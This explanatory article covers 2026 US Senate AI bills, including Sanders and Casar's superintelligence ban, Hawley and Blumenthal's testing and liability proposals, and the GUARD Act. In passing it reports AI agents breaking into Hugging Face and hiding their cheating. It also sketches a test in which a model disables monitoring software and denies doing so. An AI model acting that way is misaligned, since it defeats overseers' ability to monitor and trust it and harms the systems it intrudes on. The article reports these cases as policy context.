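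In August Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling its models or delay their release if they outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta had made similar commitments in 2025. Sanders told them that AI had now reached the critical threshold. He urged them to "pause AI development" and said it was "not too late to avoid disaster," according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site that quoted the letter.

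The companies could answer that their promises depended on their own judgment of the risk, and that they had not judged it too high. Sanders objected to leaving that judgment to them. He ended by threatening that if the three men did not act, "my colleagues and I in the US Senate will."

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders wants an outright ban on superintelligence. He announced the proposal on September 3 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban.

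Sanders and Casar published only a short summary of the bill that day, and their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming." They introduced the full text on September 23, although some reports, including one by the trade publication MeriTalk, give the earlier date. The Senate version became S. 5493 and went to the Commerce Committee, like the data center bill.

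Reports on the bill's introduction name only Sanders and Casar as sponsors, so it has no Republican sponsor and no second senator, despite what Sanders had told the three executives about his colleagues. He had looked for allies, hosting a briefing by AI experts for other senators on September 16, a day after appearing at a conference alongside the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

A much milder House bill did have sponsors from both parties. The Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and the Republican Mike Lawler of New York introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the day Sanders and Casar made their announcement. As Common Dreams pointed out, it would only have required the government's standards institute to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

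Sanders's bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

**Precursor traits.** The bill would also forbid systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, and a system with any one of them would be banned. They include the ability to automate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Romney's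 bill, by contrast, did not require tests of models that a company kept for its own use.

Under the pause, companies would have to stop developing any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of Romney's threshold. The data center in the earlier example, running at 40% of its top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, would reach 10²⁵ in about three days. Sanders had told the Senate in February that training the most advanced models would soon take 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the pause's threshold.

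The pause would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president would have considerable control over when it ended, because presidents nominate the heads of departments. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and appoint people who favored light rules. Under the data center bill, by contrast, only a new act of Congress could end the moratorium.

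Sanders wants a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, to monitor frontier systems from development onward. Developers of advanced AI would need a charter from the department to stay in business. They would have to submit plans before starting work on a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These rules are stricter than the license that Romney's group proposed and then dropped. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

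**Penalties.** Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compared this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," in which the government forces a firm to dissolve and bars it from doing business again.

The department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. Until then, the United States would coordinate with allies and use export controls to stop other countries from building it. Sanders also urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

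Some people who build AI supported all this. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, who works on software at Google DeepMind but was not speaking for the company, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

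### Does the ban already cover today's models?

The bill's definition of superintelligence changed during September. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." It also covered any system that someone could easily modify to do so. By September 23, the definition required a system to exceed human performance, not just match it, in most domains or tasks.

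The September 3 wording of Sanders and Casar's summary would make some existing AI models illegal. OpenAI released Astra on the day they published the summary, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, Astra matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, and the summary's definition would have made it illegal on its first day. Even if he was wrong, leading models in 2026 can write software, translate, explain a contract and solve mathematical problems at least as well as an average adult, and that is already a broad range.

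The introduced wording is harder to apply. A model that merely equals people would no longer count, but whether a model outperforms them depends on which people and which tasks are compared. Astra would probably beat an average adult at most written tasks but would not clearly beat the best specialist in most fields. Neither the summary nor news accounts of the full text specify whose performance is the benchmark, so a prosecutor and a defense lawyer could each pick a sensible comparison and reach opposite conclusions.

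But the precursor clause means this matters little in practice. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the clause bans models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September 23 press release, in which they warned that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are abilities on the bill's list.

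| Trait on the list | Do current systems show it? |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Probably. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research, as Reason reports |
| Hacking into computers | Yes. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Disputable. People have used AI to create new viruses, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, but a new virus is not necessarily a weapon |
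| Deceiving humans | Yes. The same agents tried to hide their cheating, as Axios reports |
| Modifying its own functions | Depends on whether editing its own instructions or software counts |

Reason is right about this. On a plain reading, the bill would outlaw the best models the leading companies had when Sanders introduced it. The ban also covers possession, so it might apply to someone who had downloaded a capable model to a home computer.

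Sanders and Casar do not seem to regard this as a mistake. Casar said in September that existing models were already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. He also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. These statements are consistent because a small model that reads X-rays has none of the listed traits and falls well below the computing threshold. The department could also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expected companies to repair some existing models instead of destroying them.

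Reason also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do before it had done any harm. The law already treats unauthorized nuclear weapons this way, and Sanders thinks the possible harm is comparable. It would be harder to tell what the bill prohibits, though. An engineer knows whether he is building a bomb, but almost any improvement to a general-purpose model might count as something that "could lead to" superintelligence.

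The criminal penalties make that vagueness more serious because they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is usually reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, so a researcher who trained a new model knowing it might learn to deceive people could arguably be committing a crime. Supporters of a ban would say this researcher should stop.

### Would a ban hand the lead to China?

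Critics had already made this objection to the data center moratorium. The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, argued that a moratorium made no sense when China was not slowing down. Trump also sees AI as a contest. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said at the United Nations the day before Sanders introduced the ban.

Some supporters of regulation also object to the United States acting alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who in 2023 urged the Senate to create an AI agency, still wants one and thinks a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. It praised the bill's sponsors but did not endorse the bill.

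These critics have a strong point because the American pause would start immediately, while the department would still have to seek an agreement with China. David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. Creating a cabinet department, fully staffing it and writing its rules could easily take longer.

Sanders's critics say the United States should slow down only if other countries do. To slow other countries down, Sanders wants Trump to seek a deal with Xi that includes a ban on superintelligence, and both of his bills use export controls. He has also collected statements from industry leaders who say they would like to slow down themselves. These statements help him less than he suggests, because two of the leaders set the same condition as his critics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, and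 Amodei of Anthropic was in favor of trying to slow down if other countries did.

Casar himself noted that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he also said that letting firms rely on voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry." That is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not address the objection about China.

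Sanders's more fundamental reply is that building superintelligence first would not be an advantage. The two sides disagree less about China than about whether the technology can be controlled. If a country could control a superintelligent system, being second might be disastrous, and Trump's view makes sense. If nobody could control it, the winner of the race would be in as much danger as the loser, and an American pause would at least remove one of the racers. But a pause would not protect Americans from a system that escaped in China, so even on his own assumptions Sanders needs the international agreement.

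The think tank ITIF (2026) made an objection that would apply even if every country stopped. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Sanders grants that AI could do a lot of good, but he doesn't think the country should accept a small or unknown chance of catastrophe to get those benefits sooner.

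### Casar's narrower ban

In early November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one. Many people who fear losing control of AI think it would happen this way, because each generation could arrive before humans could check the last. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that month that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement."

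According to Reason, Casar said in a podcast interview released on November 11 that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the next Congress and might even attract Republicans. That is plausible, because such a bill would not need a new cabinet department, and a Republican could vote for it without agreeing with Sanders about billionaires or wanting to pause every large model.

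When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the bill he had introduced with Sanders. That bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the ban would still need a definition. The closest thing in the bill is the trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

That wording would cover too much for a narrow bill. An engineer who asks a model to find an error in training code is using AI to build AI, and so is a laboratory whose system designs, trains and tests its successor with no human involved. Casar presumably wants to allow the first and stop the second. Judging by METR's estimate, Anthropic was already somewhere between the two, with AI responsible for most of the recent acceleration. The bill would have to specify how much human direction is enough, and inspectors would need a way to measure it inside a company.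 As of early December, Casar had a slogan and a list of possible supporters, but he had not named them or published the bill's text.

### The "national emergency"

On December 2, 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. His declaration had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that no vote followed and that the ban bill had not moved since it reached the Commerce Committee in September.

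Much of the speech repeated points Sanders had made in February. He warned again about jobs, democracy and children's emotional well-being, and he told Congress to stand up to the campaign money and lobbying of "the Big Tech oligarchs." But he now presented human survival as his greatest concern. Sanders said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than humans and saw "a real possibility that AI could escape human control" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Romney had used the word "terrified" in 2023, though he was thinking mainly of people with weapons.

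Sanders also pointed to outages that had disrupted banks, air travel and email a few weeks earlier, and suggested they might be the beginning of a catastrophic breakdown of the country's infrastructure. The outages were weaker evidence than the July break-in. The Trump administration denied that they were major coordinated cyberattacks, and even if AI tools had helped cause them, that would have been misuse by people rather than a loss of control.

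Sanders expected to be called alarmist and conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." He compared AI to a restaurant that makes its customers sick, which any state would close. Casar had made a similar comparison in September, when he said that advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck. The analogy supports the complaint that AI isn't inspected better than it supports a permanent ban, because health inspectors let a restaurant reopen once it has fixed the problem.

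Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, after the current version expires with this Congress. At least one new senator, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Sanders is in line to chair the labor and health committee again, which would let him schedule hearings on AI and jobs. But the Senate sent both of his AI bills to the Commerce Committee, and if it does so again, another senator will decide whether the ban gets a markup.

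## What have Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed together?

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the government to test the most capable AI models and want people harmed by AI to be able to sue the companies behind it. They have worked on AI together since May 2023. Their main bill on advanced AI had not received a vote a year after they introduced it. A narrower bill, on children and chatbots, passed a Senate committee unanimously.

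### The hearing with Sam Altman

Blumenthal opened a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, by playing a recording that imitated his voice. Software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the script. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said it would have been "really frightening" if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. But he thought the biggest nightmare might be huge job losses.

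Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb, and said nobody in the room knew. Neither he nor Blumenthal mentioned AI escaping human control in his opening statement.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence*. Gary Marcus thought the country probably needed a cabinet-level organization. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest, rather than regulation of the technology itself. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the Democrat who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading with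 senators to regulate them.

Hawley was more interested in the courts than in an agency. He told Roll Call he wanted to make it "abundantly clear" that people can sue the corporations that develop AI. He and Blumenthal had in mind social media, where Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally protects internet companies from lawsuits over what users post. Blumenthal told the hearing that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media."

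Their first AI bill together would have established that Section 230 does not protect companies against claims based on generative AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*. Altman had already told the senators that he didn't think his industry could claim that protection. If he was right, the bill would mainly have saved plaintiffs from arguing the point in court.

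### The September 2023 framework

On September 8, 2023, the two senators published an outline for a much larger law. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" would have to register with an independent oversight body and get a license from it, and the body could audit applicants. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) explained that the license requirement would cover models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and "high risk" uses such as face recognition. To get a license, a company would have to test its model for potential harm before deploying it and disclose anything that went wrong afterwards.

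The second main element was liability. The senators wanted a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for a regulator to act. According to a summary by Conventus Law, it would have covered privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms.

In their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, Blumenthal and Hawley also proposed that people should know when AI is making decisions about them and have a right to human review. They wanted strict limits on generative AI involving children. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) also lists export controls on advanced models and labels for deepfakes. Romney's framework the next spring left most of these subjects to other bills.

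Four days after publishing the framework, Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing on it, the day before Schumer's first closed forum, as Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) noted. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, but it did not come that year. The pair did not write a bill on the most capable models until September 2025, and that bill did not include a license requirement or an independent body.

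### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would require developers of frontier models to take part in a federal testing program, whose results would help Congress decide on permanent rules. In the press release *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley argued that the technology's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported."

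The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Romney's bill. It sets no condition about what the model is for, so it would include the enormous weather-forecasting model that Romney's group left out. A start-up that could never afford to train a model of that size could download one, substantially modify it, and acquire the same duties as the company that trained it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

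**What they hand over.** Developers would have to provide whatever materials the Secretary needs for the program and asks for, which could include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- the interface or other software through which it runs
- detailed information about its training and design

The Energy Department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the program, which would run standardized, classified tests. Teams with the skills of sophisticated attackers would try to get past each model's safeguards, and independent outsiders would also assess the models where feasible. Romney's bill, by contrast, relied mainly on tests that companies ran themselves.

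The department would test each system to estimate how likely it is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The term covers use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming behavior," which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system, for example by hiding what it can do. MIRI had asked Romney's group for tests of this kind, but Romney's bill ruled them out. Ten months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Hawley and Blumenthal made them a central part of their bill.

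No one could deploy a covered system without taking part in the evaluation program and handing over the requested materials. Deployment includes selling access to a model and publishing it as open source. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, whereas Romney's bill had fines of up to $1 million a day.

The bill contains no approval step, although Reason (2025) described it as requiring companies to submit information for "testing and approval." The department would give the company a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. A company that had cooperated fully could still release the model, even if the report identified serious risks.

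The bill is also stricter than Romney's because the duty to take part begins when a developer takes steps to start a training run, regardless of release. A company that planned to keep its model to itself would probably still have to let the government test it.

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. The plan would cover technical standards, licensing requirements, monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and whether to create a new agency. The bill therefore leaves the license proposed in 2023 for the Secretary to design. A president who opposed regulation could appoint a Secretary who recommended a very light version.

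The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization." Republicans rarely put that phrase in a bill. But Hawley and Blumenthal asked only for options, whereas Sanders would ban superintelligence outright. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### What one company would have to do

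The company in the earlier example, which plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations over about 87 days, would cross the threshold on the 29th day. Its duties would start earlier, when it took steps to begin the run.

During training, the Energy Department might ask how the model is designed and what data it is learning from. Once training ends, the department would ask for the weights. Its testers would try to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack. They would also give it a long task on a simulated computer network, tell it to leave the monitoring software alone, and see whether it obeys. If the model switched the monitoring off in 3 out of 100 trials and then denied doing so, the department would describe this in its report and suggest safeguards, but the company would have no legal duty to adopt them.

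If the company refused to hand over the weights for fear of a leak and released the model anyway, it would owe at least $90 million after 90 days. It could stop the fines by handing over the weights, or by both withdrawing the model and satisfying the department, because the refusal is a violation even if nobody outside the company can use the model.

The bill does not set a deadline for the department to finish its tests or define what taking part in them means. It is therefore unclear whether a company could hand over everything and release its model the next day. The company could argue that it had done all the department asked, while the department could argue that taking part includes waiting for the test to finish. The company's reading would allow the release of an untested model, while the department's would allow a slow test to hold up a release for as long as it lasted. Romney's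 bill, by contrast, gave officials 90 days to finish a review.

### The letter demanding a vote

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* went to the Commerce Committee and stayed there. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also cosponsored it, according to the bill-tracking site PRIA.

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins and the public warnings from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued in the letter, which Solender obtained. Hawley was milder with reporters, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, which he welcomed, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

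Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports discouraging public comments from congressional leaders on September 15. Majority Leader John Thune said the "right approach" was a different bill, which he was still negotiating with Amy Klobuchar. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, didn't expect any proposal to reach a vote in the time left. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate." Several people at the Senate Republicans' weekly policy lunch that day said the group had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

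The letter also could not take control of the bill from Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee and was working on Thune's bill. Cruz said the committee was working hard on a possible markup of AI legislation but questioned whether the parties would agree.

On September 29, Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed a commitment to safety values. Trump called the commitment "morally binding." The next day, Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support S. 2938 at a hearing Hawley chaired on hacking by AI agents. Neither chamber's leaders appear to have scheduled a vote on the bill since. It expires when this Congress ends in January 2027.

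### Suing AI companies

Hawley has also continued to work on the other half of the 2023 framework, liability, with two other Democrats.

In the same week as S. 2938, Hawley and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. In American law, a person injured by a defective product can usually sue the manufacturer, even if they bought nothing from it. It is less clear whether this applies to software, which companies often describe as a service. The sponsors argue in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, that the threat of lawsuits would encourage companies to design systems safely instead of rushing them to market.

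In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, families sued after teenagers who had formed intimate "relationships" with chatbots took their own lives. *Reason* points out that the First Amendment currently protects social media companies from liability for the speech their algorithms show people, but that nobody yet knows how far it protects AI companies. If courts decide that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, Congress may not be able to remove that protection by calling the chatbot a product.

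The 2026 bill, with Chris Murphy of Connecticut, addresses AI agents that hack. Hawley announced it on September 29, and the two senators had introduced it by October 1. That day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable. Hawley said a company would be liable for designing an agent recklessly and a user for deploying one recklessly. "They're a product," he said of agents at the September 30 hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He argued that if an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it recklessly should be responsible.

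The word "recklessly" affects what a victim would have to prove. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI was both developer and operator. To win under a recklessness standard, Hugging Face would probably have to show that OpenAI knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason. OpenAI could respond that it had not foreseen such an attack. The next company would have a harder time arguing this, because the industry now knows about the July attack.

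Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University who testified at the hearing, wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability. Under that standard, Hugging Face would have to prove that the agents caused the damage, but not that OpenAI had been careless. Ohm also said criminal law may be a poor fit because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a requirement written with human offenders in mind. This is a serious obstacle when an agent starts hacking without being told to, though not when a thief sends an agent to rob a bank.

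Lawsuits also come after the damage. They could do a lot to discourage carelessness that loses a hospital a day's work, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. So a senator worried mainly about catastrophe has a reason to want testing as well, as Hawley does. At the same hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, recommended requiring evaluations during development and while companies use models internally. He also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning that AI agents produce, so that investigators could trace what an agent did and why.

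Altman, the star witness in 2023, declined Hawley's invitation to this hearing. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

### Counting lost jobs

Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Under the bill, employers could still replace workers with AI, but large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off because of it, and the department would publish the totals.

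Better figures would be useful to both sides. Sanders's job-loss figures are estimates, while this bill would produce a count of actual layoffs. That count would still depend on employers' explanations. A company that cuts 500 jobs after having a bad year and buying AI software can give either reason. It might blame AI to impress investors, or the bad year to avoid criticism.

### The GUARD Act

Of Hawley and Blumenthal's joint bills, the GUARD Act has advanced furthest. It would ban AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, for anyone under 18. It would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them toward self-harm or violence. All chatbots would have to tell users of any age that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

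On April 30, 2026, the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act while parents of children who had died or hurt themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. The vote was 22 to 0. Hawley told Fox News that the committee had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry," and he called on Thune to bring the bill to the floor (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Fox News).

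This is stronger evidence of bipartisan support than anything S. 2938 has produced, because 22 senators had to vote yes or no. But it concerns a present harm rather than loss of control.

A unanimous committee vote also doesn't mean a bill will become law. Hawley and Durbin's STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material, cleared the same committee unanimously in 2023 but expired when that Congress ended. It had to clear the committee again in June 2025.

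Critics think the GUARD Act would affect many more people than the children it is meant for. Civil liberties and privacy groups object that its language is too broad, The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. To enforce a ban on minors, a company has to check the ages of its adult users too. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for the think tank ITIF, argues that age verification and blanket bans did not work for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

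Parental controls only help children whose parents know about the chatbot and turn the controls on. But Ambrose's objection is stronger against the ban on AI companions than against the criminal penalties, because a law against chatbots that urge a child toward self-harm is itself a safeguard against a documented harm.

### Is mandatory testing a barrier to release?

The first objection to S. 2938 concerns its effect on companies that want to release a model. *S 2938 Introduced* (2025), a post on the security regulation blog Chemical Facility Security News, concedes that the bill does not let the Energy Department regulate AI developers. But it argues that requiring companies to hand over information, under threat of fines, creates a "de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to grow into an active one. That prediction is fair, and the sponsors would be unlikely to deny it, because their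 bill requires the Energy Secretary, within a year, to recommend permanent oversight.

The blog also notes that the bill provides no new money, so the department would have to pay for skilled testers and a great deal of computing power from its existing budget. If it could not, tests would be slow. It is unclear whether companies would have to wait for them, but if so, the delays would be very expensive.

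Companies would also have trouble knowing what the department was looking for. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that it includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction." Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. The bill's adverse incidents also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets." Testing a single model can show whether it will help with a cyberattack, but not how it will affect the labor market. These definitions would do more harm if release depended on passing the tests, but in S. 2938 they mostly determine what the department studies and reports.

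Security is a more awkward problem for the sponsors. A company that handed over its weights would be trusting the government to protect a copy of its most valuable property, and the bill contains no specific rules for storing it. The Energy Department has long experience with nuclear secrets, but storing the weights there would give foreign spies another target, possibly one with copies from several companies.

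Hawley's description of the bill as "a little more process" is his best reply to the general complaint about delay. If the administration already tests models informally, companies have shown that they can tolerate testing, and the main change would be that they could no longer refuse. Blumenthal's reply dates from 2023, when he said at Altman's hearing that "sensible safeguards are not in opposition to innovation" because people won't accept a technology they don't trust. Neither reply settles how long a company must wait, but the senators could do so by adding a deadline to the bill.

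### Hawley's isolation

Hawley also faces difficulty within his own party. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. At a hearing Hawley chaired two weeks later, his fellow Republicans mostly sounded more like Trump than like him. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life." Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country must keep innovating to avoid falling behind China.

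The Democrats at the hearing wanted mandatory standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey said there was a growing understanding that Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments, which might prove to be "empty declarations." Hawley agreed that binding rules were needed. His agreement makes his bills bipartisan but does not bring many Republican votes.

Hawley has more Republican support on some AI questions than on others. Every Republican who voted on the GUARD Act in the Judiciary Committee supported it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, but he wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to then make some of them law. At the September hearing, Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses how Congress could legislate on incident reporting, which would give the government some of the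 information that S. 2938 is meant to collect.

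## Why do senators who disagree on most things agree that AI is dangerous?

Senators who call AI dangerous usually have one of four dangers in mind: it could help enemies attack the country, make a few companies too powerful while putting people out of work, harm children, or escape human control. Senators who put different dangers first tend to prefer different remedies, which helps explain why their shared alarm has produced such different bills. Some opponents of new rules share these fears.

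### National security

In December 2024, Romney's group presented its bill as a way to protect national security from weapons developed with AI (Office of Sen. Angus King, *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"*, 2024). Republicans can accept this argument more easily than most others for regulation because they already expect the government to control dangerous weapons.

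Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, focused first on the military's use of AI. In March 2026 she introduced a bill to stop the Defense Department from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorization and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). She also said at the time that the United States had to win the AI race against China.

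In an interview on December 6, Slotkin called for the first time for an immediate pause in developing the most advanced AI models, as Popli (2026) reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. She also wanted to stop the construction of new data centers and the sale of powerful chips to China. Her plan also includes an "AI Bill of Rights", according to McNamara (2026) in *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*.

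Slotkin compared AI with nuclear technology. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports her view that the country has set "left and right limits" on a globally dangerous idea before. She wants a joint committee for AI similar to the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee civilian and military atomic energy.

Other politicians draw different lessons from the same nuclear comparison. In his August letter to AI executives, Sanders argued that they should stop, citing the head of the CIA's description of AI models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons." Roll Call reported that Thom Tillis wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

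The history supports only part of Slotkin's plan. Congress took charge of atomic energy in 1946, but the government already owned that technology, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. Congressional oversight also did not pause the building of bombs. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the joint committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, urged President Truman to develop the hydrogen bomb.

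The comparison between AI and nuclear technology works best for chips. Like enriched uranium, the most advanced AI chips are physical objects that few organizations can make, so a government can count them and stop shipments. A model's weights are much harder to control because a thief can copy them like any other computer file.

### Corporate power and jobs

Sanders has always given this reason. On April 16, 2026, he told a press conference that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other very rich men wanted to "replace human workers." The union leaders beside him also spoke of "oligarchs," according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

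Hawley made a similar complaint from the right at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, arguing that the AI revolution was working against ordinary working people and in favor of a rich and powerful elite. He prefers to limit that elite's power through lawsuits and public counts of layoffs. Sanders would go much further and give the government a 50% stake in the major AI companies, with enough votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

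Even Trump has shown interest in public ownership. On June 5, 2026, he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes, under which the American public "essentially becomes a partner." But he was talking about sharing the money, and Sanders also wants veto power.

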